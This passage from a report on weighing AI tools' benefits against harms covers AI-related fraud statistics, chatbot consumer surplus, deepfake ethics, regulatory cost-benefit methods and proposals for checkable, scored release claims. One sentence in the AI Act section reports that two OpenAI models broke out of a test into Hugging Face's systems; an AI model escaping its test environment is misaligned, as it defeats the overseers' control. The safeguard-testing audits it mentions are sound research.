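(These are the six largest types by money, plus two that matter for other reasons. The FBI's full list of crime types covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.)

Investment fraud made up about 71 per cent of the AI losses. The FBI says fraudsters use chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations, and synthetic videos of celebrities and executives to sell bogus schemes. But it applies the "AI related" label to any complaint that mentions AI. The total would therefore include someone who lost money to a fake fund that advertised an AI trading program, even if the fraudsters wrote every message themselves, but leave out someone who chatted with a language model for months without noticing.

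The FBI suspects that it is missing cases. It infers from the total cost of investment fraud, more than 8 billion dollars, that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

The crime for which voice cloning is best known is the "distress" scam, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a copy of the relative's voice. Victims reported losing just over 5 million dollars to these scams in 2025. The FBI does not make clear whether that figure covers only the cases involving AI, but even if it does, it is well under one per cent of all reported losses from AI-related crime.

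The scam is also older than cheap voice cloning. The FBI's *2022 Elder Fraud Report* covers the year before ElevenLabs opened its voice cloner to the public. That year, almost 400 people over 60 reported calls from someone posing as a grandchild or other relative, and they lost about $3.8 million. InvestmentNews' *US seniors lost a reported $1.2B to investment fraud in 2023* reports 200 such complaints from the same age group the next year. Counts this small can rise or fall with how many victims choose to report, so they can't show whether cloning has made the scam more common.

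### Why 12 per cent of 68 billion dollars is not an estimate

A survey can reach people who never complained to anyone. For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), the polling company and the Stop Scams Alliance, an anti-fraud group, questioned 5,173 American adults early that year. Of these, 5.8 per cent said that a scammer had deceived them out of money in 2025, and they had lost 4,371 dollars on average. Gallup scaled this up to the whole adult population:

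$$0.058 \times 267.2 \text{ million adults} \times 4{,}371 \text{ dollars} \approx 68 \text{ billion dollars}$$

A few very large losses pull the average up, so the total is uncertain. Gallup gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 114 billion dollars. It asked each household only about its most costly scam, so the estimate is too low if many households were scammed more than once.

Respondents said that 12 per cent of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. Twelve per cent of 68 billion dollars is about 8 billion, nine times the FBI's figure, and somebody will surely quote it. The trouble is that Gallup's 12 per cent is a share of scams and not a share of money. Write T for total losses, s for the share of scams that involve AI, and r for the average loss in an AI scam divided by the average loss in all scams. Then

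$$\text{losses in AI scams} = T \times s \times r$$

Multiplying 12 per cent by 68 billion assumes that r, the ratio of the average loss in cases involving AI to the average loss in all cases, equals one. In the FBI's data r is about 1.9. Complaints that mention AI average 39,900 dollars and all complaints average 20,700, so 2.2 per cent of complaints account for 4.3 per cent of the money lost. Gallup did not publish r, and the result depends heavily on it.

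In the survey, scams on anyone in the household cost 5,578 dollars on average, with a median of 500. Suppose there are 100 such scams, 12 of them AI scams. If each AI scam cost 500 dollars, the 12 would account for about one per cent of the money lost, or 0.7 billion dollars nationally. If each cost 40,000 dollars, roughly the FBI's average, they would account for 86 per cent, or more than 58 billion.

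The 12 per cent figure has other weaknesses. It comes from 472 people, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. It includes scams on other household members, whereas the 68 billion figure covers only the respondents' own losses. The victims also decided for themselves whether AI was involved, which Gallup warns is hard to detect.

### Losses that officials never hear about

Gallup also found that victims reported only 13 per cent of scams to federal law enforcement or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The rate rose with the size of the loss, from 3 per cent for losses under 125 dollars to 11 per cent for losses up to 2,000 dollars and 20 per cent for larger losses. Many victims told nobody because they didn't think doing so would get their money back.

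Dividing reported losses by a reporting rate looks like an easy correction. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) does this with rates from a study that matched victims in nine of the agency's court cases against its complaint records. In cases with an average loss under 1,000 dollars, 2 per cent of victims had complained; in the others, 6.7 per cent had. People reported 154 million dollars in smaller losses in 2024 and 12.6 billion in larger ones, so

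$$\frac{0.154}{0.02} + \frac{12.6}{0.067} \approx 7.7 + 188 \approx 196 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Nearly all of that total comes from applying the 6.7 per cent rate to very large losses, but none of the nine cases had an average loss of 10,000 dollars or more. Among people over 60, losses above 100,000 dollars made up 5 per cent of loss reports and 68 per cent of the money reported lost. If people who lose their life savings complain at a higher rate than 6.7 per cent, the true total is far lower. The FTC stresses this uncertainty and gives a range of 10.1 to 81.5 billion dollars for older people alone.

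*The Scam Economy* (2026), from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, adjusts the 2024 figures in its own way and estimates the cost at 119 billion dollars or more. Careful estimates from overlapping data therefore put the annual cost of scams at 68, 119 and 196 billion dollars, and these totals include scams whether or not AI played a part.

The same correction for underreporting could raise the FBI's figure of $893 million in AI losses to $4.5 billion using Gallup's reporting rate for larger losses, or $13 billion using the FTC's. Neither estimate is very reliable, because nobody knows whether people who suspect AI was involved file complaints more or less often than other victims.

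### The tool, and the fraud without it

When developers release a tool, their claims are about that tool, but none of these figures shows which tool was used. The FBI's label covers text generators, cloned voices, synthetic videos and cases where AI is only mentioned, and a victim who hears a cloned voice cannot tell which company's software made it. Investigators did trace the recording used in the fake Biden call, but they needed a specialist firm and a company that was willing to cooperate.

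Identifying the tool would still not give the marginal effect, which is the harm beyond what the same criminals would have done without it. The FBI's investment figures give an idea of how much room that leaves. Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about 145,000 dollars, and other investment complaints about 117,000. Three stories fit these averages:

- AI made the same frauds more lucrative. It then added about 28,000 dollars to each of 4,356 cases, or 123 million dollars in all, a fifth of the 632 million.
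- AI brought fraudsters victims they would never otherwise have reached. It then added the whole 632 million.
- People who lose more write fuller complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. It may then have added nothing.

Trends over time don't settle the matter either. The FTC (2026) reported that Americans lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Cheap voice cloning and capable chatbots arrived in the middle of that period, but fraudsters gained other advantages too. Between 2020 and 2024, the money older people reported losing to scams that began on social media rose nearly ninefold, and their reported losses in cryptocurrency rose more than twentyfold.

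### What chatbots are worth to their users

Economists measure benefits to users as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay 30 dollars a month for a service that costs 20 has a surplus of 10 dollars. When a service is free, its whole value to the user is surplus. National income statistics don't include this surplus because they add up what people spend.

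People are bad at naming the most they would pay for something. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed large online experiments in which people make choices instead. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum picked at random for each person from seven between 1 and 500 dollars.

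One answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but 1,908 answers show how acceptance rises with the offer. The economists fitted a curve to them:

$$\Pr(\text{accept } p) = \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)$$

Here p is the sum offered, Λ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and α and β are the values that fit the answers best. The median value is the sum that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals:

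$$\text{mean value} = \int_0^{500} \left[1 - \Pr(\text{accept } p)\right] dp$$

In March 2026 the mean consumer surplus per user was 124.50 dollars a month, and the median was 11.48. Multiplying the mean by 115.3 million adult users and twelve months gives 172 billion dollars a year, up from 116 billion in July 2025. Collis had earlier done the same calculation for 2024 and got 97 billion dollars. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which he and Brynjolfsson compare that 97 billion with about 7 billion dollars of American revenue for the companies that sell the tools.

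The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the average value per user had fallen slightly.

The mean is far higher than the median because the benefits are spread unevenly. Twelve per cent of respondents refused even 500 dollars to give up every chatbot for a month. Each of their answers is counted as 500 dollars, so together they account for about 60 dollars of the 124.50 mean, or nearly half. Half of all users would accept less than 12 dollars.

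Brynjolfsson and his colleagues list the main limits of their estimate. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people's answers to hypothetical offers can differ from what they do. The respondents belonged to an online panel. The 500-dollar cap probably makes the total too low. The one-month period probably does too, because losing the tools for a year might hurt more than twelve times as much as losing them for a month. The total also leaves out companies' profits and any effect on other people, good or bad.

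A more important limit for release claims is that the survey asked about all chatbots together, while a person who lost only one could switch to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools did not value them significantly more than people who used one, and that valuations did not differ among users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Both findings are consistent with the tools being close substitutes. If one company withdrew its chatbot, its users might therefore lose very little. The 183 billion dollars is the value of the whole market, so no developer can claim it for one release.

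The survey also does not cover the tools at issue in most disputes about deepfakes. No one has made a comparable estimate for voice cloners or face swappers. About a third of the respondents used AI for pictures, sound or video, but they did not value it significantly more or less than other respondents did.

The method also counts any use that a person values. If a swindler in the sample refused 500 dollars to give up a chatbot that writes his fraudulent letters, his refusal raised the estimate of the benefit.

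### Two hundred to one

Dividing 183 billion dollars of surplus by 893 million of reported losses gives a ratio of about 200 to one. If fraud were the only harm from chatbots and money the only measure, the benefits would very probably exceed the harm. Scaling up the reported losses at the FTC's rate still leaves a ratio of about 14 to one, and part of the 893 million has nothing to do with chatbots.

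The ratio doesn't apply to voice cloners, because the benefit and the harm come from different kinds of tools. A voice-cloning company that cited the 183 billion would be claiming a benefit that comes from another kind of tool.

Even for chatbots, monetary estimates leave out a great deal. They omit the damage that chatbots may do to their users' health, as the families of Character.AI and ChatGPT users allege in court, as well as stolen data, propaganda and illustrators' lost income. They also omit most of the gains to employers whose staff work faster, which trials have measured in customer support and programming. A fuller account would need figures for all of these, and several have no agreed unit of measurement.

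### Gains and losses to different people

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks argued that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Cost-benefit analysis grew out of this test, and people who claim that benefits outweigh harms also rely on it, usually without knowing it. The test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do. In Gallup's survey, victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of scams.

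The losses fall on fewer people than the gains do, and somewhat more often on disadvantaged people. Ash (2026) reports in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* that in 2025 scammers took money from 7 per cent of adults without a bachelor's degree and 4 per cent of those with one. The rate was 5 per cent among white adults, 8 per cent among Black adults and 9 per cent among Hispanic adults. The rate did not vary with age. These figures cover all scams, whether or not they involved AI.

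The same loss also does more harm to a poorer household. Among affected households earning less than 80,000 dollars a year, 58 per cent told Gallup the scam had caused moderate or severe hardship, compared with 46 per cent of all affected households. One woman in her sixties lost 100 dollars, which could have paid for a month's petrol or her phone bill.

Economists sometimes adjust for this by assuming that an extra dollar matters in inverse proportion to what a person already has. Suppose a release brings 5,000 people a benefit of one dollar each, and each has 50,000 dollars a year to live on. It also leads to one fraud, which takes 5,000 dollars from somebody with 25,000. In dollars the release breaks even. With the adjustment, the victim's loss is more than twice the combined gain:

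$$\ln\frac{25{,}000}{20{,}000} \approx 0.22 \qquad 5{,}000 \times \ln\frac{50{,}001}{50{,}000} \approx 0.10$$

A defender of release can answer that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. More than half of American adults use generative AI, so most people run a small risk of fraud and get a useful tool in return, much as drivers accept the risks of roads. That argument is fair for fraud but works badly for sexual deepfakes, because abusers choose their victims, and nearly all the people depicted in the deepfake variants that researchers examined were women.

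### Harms without a price

In the FBI's AI figures, 214 complaints concerned the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Losses in these complaints totalled 9,866 dollars, about 46 dollars per complaint and roughly 0.001 per cent of all AI-related losses. Ranking harms by financial loss would place the abuse of children below almost everything else in the report, including counterfeit goods.

The column records the money that victims lost, and children have little money. The same pattern appears in sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish someone's intimate pictures, whether or not AI is involved. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 reports in 2025 and lost an average of about 115 dollars. Victims over 60 filed about half as many and lost an average of about 2,400 dollars, but this does not mean the threat is twenty times worse for them.

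Even in ordinary fraud, the money is only part of the harm. Seventy-three per cent of people in households that had suffered a scam told Gallup the scam had damaged their mental health or wellbeing. Some of the people Gallup interviewed at length thought this was worse than the financial loss.

No market sets a price for avoiding a sexual deepfake, and the method that works for chatbots fails here. An economist could ask people how much money they would accept to let a stranger circulate a sexual deepfake of them. Many would refuse any amount, so the 500-dollar cap that is a technical detail in the chatbot study would determine the result. The answers would also depend on wealth. A poor woman might be forced to accept less than a rich one, so the same picture would appear to harm her less.

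### Wrongs that do no harm

All of this assumes that a deepfake is bad only because of the harm it does. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that a deepfake can wrong someone without harming them. He starts with a hypothetical case from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman from pictures she put online herself. The technology guarantees that neither she nor anyone else will ever learn that it exists. The deepfake can't affect her reputation, career or state of mind, yet Öhman thinks most people would still say the man did something wrong.

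Kirkpatrick explains this by comparing it with trespass, which wrongs an owner even when it damages nothing, and with a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B 50 pounds and intends to pay, but B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque to himself for exactly 50 pounds. B gets what he was owed, but he has taken over a decision that belonged to A. Kirkpatrick argues that people similarly have an interest in deciding who may use their face or voice to generate new performances. A deepfake made without permission violates that interest whatever happens next, but a drawing does not, because it interprets a person without using their biometric features as raw material.

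Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that distributing a false depiction of someone without consent is wrong in itself, but they don't think it is obvious that making pornographic deepfakes and keeping them private is inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick accepts that intuitions conflict more about private deepfakes than about other wrongs that cause no harm. He offers his theory to people who already share his judgement that private deepfakes are wrong, so it can't refute those who see them as fantasies aided by technology.

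If Kirkpatrick is right, misuse makes up a larger share, which is a problem for release claims. The almost 35,000 variants on Civitai that reproduce real people would count as misuse unless those people had agreed, even if the variants produced no indecent pictures.

Second, a wrong of this kind is hard to weigh against benefits. B can't defend his forgery by showing that he spent the 50 pounds on something useful. If a person has a right that others not generate pictures of her, the fact that ten thousand strangers greatly enjoy the pictures is not obviously a reason to override it.

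Kirkpatrick's argument is about the people who make deepfakes, however, so it does not directly apply to a developer who publishes a general image generator. It is much stronger against a tool whose ordinary operation is the wrong he describes, such as a variant that only reproduces one particular woman's likeness, or a service that clones any voice a customer uploads without checking whose it is.

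### How regulators weigh unlike things

The practical reply to these objections is that governments routinely compare money with things that have no price. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over 13 million dollars when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, not on what anybody would accept in exchange for being killed. If 100,000 people would each pay 130 dollars to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay 13 million dollars to save, on average, one life.

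Regulators have used similar methods for sexual violence. When the US Department of Justice issued rules against sexual abuse in prisons in 2012, it put dollar figures on the harm of rape and calculated how many cases the rules would have to prevent to justify their cost. Many people find such a calculation distasteful, but the government must still decide whether to adopt the rules, and either way it places some value on the victims.

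The second half of that calculation is more useful here because it doesn't require agreement on a price. Suppose an image generator gives its users benefits worth $10 million a year, and each year people use it to make sexual pictures of 2,000 others without their consent. The release does more good than harm only if the average harm to each victim is less than $5,000. Readers who can't put an exact price on that harm may still be sure it is greater than $5,000.

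American federal law provides a rough measure of the harm to each victim. Since 2022 it has let people sue anyone who shares their intimate pictures without consent and claim a fixed 150,000 dollars instead of proving their losses. At that rate, the harm to 67 victims would cancel the whole benefit in the example. Legislators set such sums partly to deter, so the figure probably overstates the average harm, but the release would break even only if the figure were thirty times too high.

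Different kinds of harm and benefit can be compared, so the objection that some harms have no price is weaker than it first appears. The objection that the people harmed have not consented is stronger. The value placed on preventing a death comes from people's own decisions about risks to themselves, while a developer that weighs a stranger's humiliation against its customers' enjoyment is deciding for her. The developer also profits if it finds that the benefits are greater, and a transport department generally has no such financial interest.

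Governments also ban some uses without weighing the benefits against the harms. No agency asks whether demand for images of child sexual abuse is large enough to justify allowing them. Britain has made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it, which is consistent with Kirkpatrick's position in his disagreement with Story and Jenkins. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such pictures, not those who only make them. How much anyone enjoyed the result is irrelevant under both laws. But both apply to what a person does with a tool, so a developer can obey them while releasing software that makes these crimes easy.

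## What evidence would make a release claim accountable

A developer can obey the laws on sexual deepfakes without ever finding out whether its prediction about a tool came true. Most release claims also lack criteria for judging them wrong, so the developer can say afterwards that it meant something milder. To hold a developer to a claim, outsiders need those criteria before release and evidence of the tool's effects afterwards.

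### Six parts of a checkable claim

A developer who wants others to be able to check a claim has to settle six things in advance:

1. The quantity: what somebody will count, defined so that two strangers would get the same number.
2. The population: which users, countries and versions of the tool the number covers.
3. The comparison: what would probably have happened without the release.
4. The date on which somebody will do the counting.
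5. The data source, which has to be open to people the developer doesn't control.
6. The consequence: what the developer will do if the claim turns out to be wrong.

In January 2023, ElevenLabs said it saw its technology "overwhelmingly applied to positive use". According to Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused*, the company was considering requiring payment details or identity documents from anyone who wanted to clone a voice, and even closing the feature and checking each request by hand. But it named no level of misuse that would trigger any of these measures.

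Here is the same claim with all six parts. Every number, date and arrangement in it is invented.

> From 1 March to 31 August, our customers in Britain will make about 5 million clips with cloned voices. No more than 0.2 per cent of them (10,000 clips) will use the voice of a real person whose recorded consent we do not hold. We will not open cloning in Australia until September. By 31 August, reports of cloned-voice fraud in Britain will be no more than 10 per cent above the level that Australia's trend would predict. In September, a university that we do not fund will draw 100,000 clips at random from our records and publish how many use a real person's voice without recorded consent. If we exceed either limit, we will switch off cloning for every customer who cannot supply the speaker's recorded consent. We are 90 per cent confident of staying within both.

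The claim defines misuse as a missing consent record because an auditor can look for a record but can't observe a customer's intentions. The definition is imperfect because it counts a comedian's imitation of the prime minister as misuse and misses a clip whose speaker consented under pressure. But two auditors would get the same figure, and the claim gives a number of clips as well as a share, so an increase in total use can't hide a rise in the number of victims.

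A developer can get a comparison by releasing the tool in one country first. Suppose that after a release in Britain, reports of cloned-voice fraud rise from 400 to 520 there and from 200 to 250 in Australia, where the tool is not yet available. At Australia's growth rate of 25 per cent, Britain would have reached 500 reports, so the release seems to account for 20 extra reports, or 4 per cent, which is within the limit. However, a customer in Britain can telephone a victim in Australia, which would raise the Australian figure and hide part of the effect.

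The sample has to be large because the share is small. If the true share is exactly 0.2 per cent, a sample of 100,000 clips will contain about 200 without consent, and the estimate will usually fall between 0.17 and 0.23 per cent. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 20, and the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.11 to 0.29 per cent. If auditors find no misuse in *n* clips, they can be 95 per cent sure only that the true share is below about 3/*n*.

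Publishers of open weights have no records to sample, but they can forecast something outsiders can count. When Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, it could have predicted that people would post no more than 500 (an invented figure) variants depicting an identifiable person by the end of the year. Hawkins and colleagues later found 1,271 among the variants they examined, using only public records. The company couldn't have recalled the model, but it could have promised to hold back the next one if the count exceeded its forecast.

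### Scoring a forecast

A developer who states a confidence level lets other people keep score. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A developer that is 90 per cent confident of staying within its limits scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it does and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25 each time.

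The score also discourages exaggeration. If a developer privately believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*, its expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A developer who believes 60 per cent and announces 90 raises its expected score from 0.24 to 0.33.

A single bad score proves little, since a good forecaster who says "90 per cent" will still be wrong one time in ten. A track record is more informative, and a developer can make several forecasts about one release, including forecasts of benefit. The developer and results in this table are invented.

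| Forecast for the first year | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips without consent stay below 0.2 per cent | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| The detector still recognises nine in ten clips after a telephone call | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| At least 2,000 patients are using their own cloned voice | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Outside testers fail to clone any politician on the forbidden list | 95% | No | 0.90 |
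| Police make fewer than 100 requests to trace a clip | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.48, much worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50% to every question. After a year with that score, people would have good reason to discount the developer's next promise.

Such forecasts are unusual. In June 2018 the legal researcher Rebecca Crootof bet that a deepfake video would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quotes the terms from Wired. More than two million people had to watch the video before anyone debunked it, and the stake was a Manhattan cocktail. No known video met those terms in time. If Crootof thought she had a better than even chance of winning, her forecast has a Brier score above 0.25, where 0 is perfect.

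Her bet also shows how a precise forecast can miss related harms. The fake Biden call of 2024 would not have won her the bet, even if it had still been open, because the call was audio and reached thousands of people, not millions. Similarly, a developer that promises few misuses of one precisely described kind may keep its promise while people abuse the tool in another way. Several forecasts, some written by the developer's critics, would make that less likely.

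### Totals of use and counts of misuse

Companies seldom publish misuse counts alongside total usage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the useful data into three kinds: where developers have built a model into products, what people do with those products, and what harm results. Anthropic and OpenAI release some anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure is limited.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and companies disclosed least about subjects that included how people use their models and with what effect. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney, which sells an image generator, and xAI, which makes Grok, scored lowest, at 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers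 rewrote many of the questions and added companies in 2025. None of the 13 specialises in voice cloning or face swapping, so the index has no scores for the firms whose claims are most in dispute.

Published policies on monitoring also have gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares what leading developers disclose about monitoring their models after release. Meta's documents describe rewards for people who find flaws, output checks and simulated attacks, but no monitoring of users.

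A large number can also mislead when it is given without a total. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70 per cent of them automatically. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. If it was only a tenth, most of it went unlabelled.

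### Incident reports

Public archives of AI incidents depend on what volunteers submit and journalists notice. One monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, scans news headlines around the world, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025). Such archives are good for learning that a kind of harm exists. They are poor for deciding whether it is growing, because

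$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{chance that someone reports a harm}$$

If reports of abuse triple from 200 to 600 while use grows sixfold, harm per use has halved, unless people have become less likely to report it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives this as the reason to estimate exposure and harm separately, since without separate estimates nobody can tell a more harmful system from a more popular one.

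Governments collect better reports in other fields. The American road safety regulator, for example, runs a portal where drivers report defects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar system for AI that takes reports from both developers and users. A California law now requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, which cover deaths, catastrophic damage and loss of control over a model. A fraud committed with a cloned voice would not qualify. As of May 2026, most uses of AI worldwide fell outside any duty to report incidents.

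### Access for outside researchers

The European Union has gone furthest in giving researchers a right to company data. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for private data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, study a risk to society at large, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator has 80 working days to decide or explain a delay. If it approves, the company can ask for changes but can't refuse for commercial reasons alone.

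In October 2025, on the day the portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the application was rejected in February for failing five of seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they were researchers, because they had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator, which decides on TikTok, could not accept. They had treated the application as a request for a research grant, and concluded that it was a legal procedure for which a university needs its lawyers and security staff from the start.

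By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications for data access, some of them about AI features (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). The next day a Commission official said that nobody had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). By September the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using its access to examine whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

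The rule has not applied to most generative tools because few of them are platforms of that size. But on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the duties start in January 2027. They think it is unsettled whether those duties cover the ordinary chat function, where most people use ChatGPT and where a researcher would look for fraud or emotional dependence.

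### Test accounts and surveys of victims

Outsiders can open an account and try to misuse a tool without needing anyone's data. The audits of voice cloners in 2024 and 2025 did this, and they remain the best public evidence on whether safeguards work. They measure the fraction of misuse attempts that a tool lets through, but not how many customers make such attempts.

The main weakness of outside tests is that nobody repeats them on a schedule. If the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran its 240 tests again each year, a fall in successful fakes from 80 to 70 per cent would be larger than chance usually produces, and a developer could forecast the next result. Testers also take a legal risk, because many companies' terms forbid attempts to get round their safeguards. A developer could easily promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith.

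Victim surveys can provide evidence of harm without a developer's cooperation. In 2024 Umbach and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes of them, and 1.8 per cent admitted doing such things to others. But people can report only the deepfakes they know about, and few victims can name the software used, so a survey shows the harm from a whole class of tools rather than from one developer's tool. Fraud data have gaps for the same reasons.

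Most debates about a tool's effect start after its release, when it is too late to collect a baseline. If researchers asked a new sample the same questions every six months, they would at least have a baseline from before the next major release.

### Legal duties that require evidence

Some laws already make companies produce evidence about their products at different times. The last column shows what each law would require of a small company that sells voice cloning.

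| Duty | When the company must have evidence | Who checks | Small voice-cloning company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-risk reports for medicines, EU | Every six months at first, then less often | Medicines regulators | Nothing |
| Evidence for advertising claims, US | Before the advertisement appears | Federal Trade Commission, if it investigates | Evidence for what it says in its advertising |
| Digital Services Act, EU | Every year | Outside auditors and the Commission | Nothing, below 45 million monthly users |
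| AI Act rules on general-purpose models, EU | Before release and afterwards | The Commission's AI Office | Probably only the separate duty to mark synthetic output |
| Take It Down Act, US | Never | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | Nothing |

Medicine has the most complete system for checking a maker's claim that its product does more good than harm. After a drug goes on sale in the EU, its maker normally reports every six months for two years, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In each report, the maker estimates how many patients have taken the drug, lists the suspected side effects to date, reviews new evidence of benefit, and judges whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Regulators can then change the instructions, or suspend or withdraw the drug.

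The system for reporting drug side effects works less well than its design suggests, because doctors and patients report only a small part of the side effects they see. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. Drug makers also start with a controlled trial comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't, which no developer of a voice cloner has. And a patient who suffers a side effect at least chose to take the drug, unlike the person whose voice a fraudster copies.

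Since a case against the drug company Pfizer in 1972, the US Federal Trade Commission has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much damage a false claim would do. In 2025 the commission applied this rule to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. Independent tests had found it 53 per cent accurate on general text. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence and to notify its customers.

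This rule might require a developer that advertised "99 per cent positive use" to show how it calculated the figure. But the rule protects buyers, and a buyer of voice-cloning software may not care what other customers do with it. The rule also doesn't cover vague claims or the ethics statements in research papers, which are the most common forms of release claim.

### The European rules on platforms and models

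The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks from the design or use of their services. The risk categories include illegal content, gender-based violence, the protection of minors and serious harm to people's wellbeing (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The platforms must also reduce the risks they find and pay for independent audits. Fines for a breach can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Under the audit rules, auditors must have a high but not absolute level of confidence that they haven't missed an omission or error (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

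Scott and Jahangir read the reports that had appeared by December 2026. In its report, X, which is under investigation over the sexual images that Grok made, acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images that people make elsewhere and bring to X. Readers who knew that Grok had posted millions of images that winter would want to see the company's own count. The law let X choose how to describe its risks, and X avoided describing the risk that outsiders had already measured.

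Auditors sometimes disagree with the company that pays them. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that people would move to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub's refusal after the first bad audit also shows that a bad audit changes little until a regulator acts on it. As Scott and Jahangir note, audit reports measure companies against the risks the law lists and don't establish whether users are safe.

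The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document those models. Providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks, monitor the models after release and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

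For a release claim, the Commission's power to evaluate matters most, because it means the Commission doesn't have to accept a company's description of its own safeguards. The obstacle is capacity, since the evaluation unit has 36 staff, as Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In July, shortly before the Commission gained these powers, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

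Most voice cloners and face swappers do one thing, so the rules on general-purpose models probably don't apply to them, but two other parts of the Act might. One requires providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic output. The other, in force since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the subject's consent, or child sexual abuse material. This ban is too recent to know how regulators will treat a general image generator that people can adapt to make such material.

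The American Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. That should help victims, but the Act imposes no duty on whoever released the tool used to make the image, and it doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they get. Those totals would be among the best evidence available on the effects of image generators, and Congress could require platforms to publish them by adding one sentence to the law.

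### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

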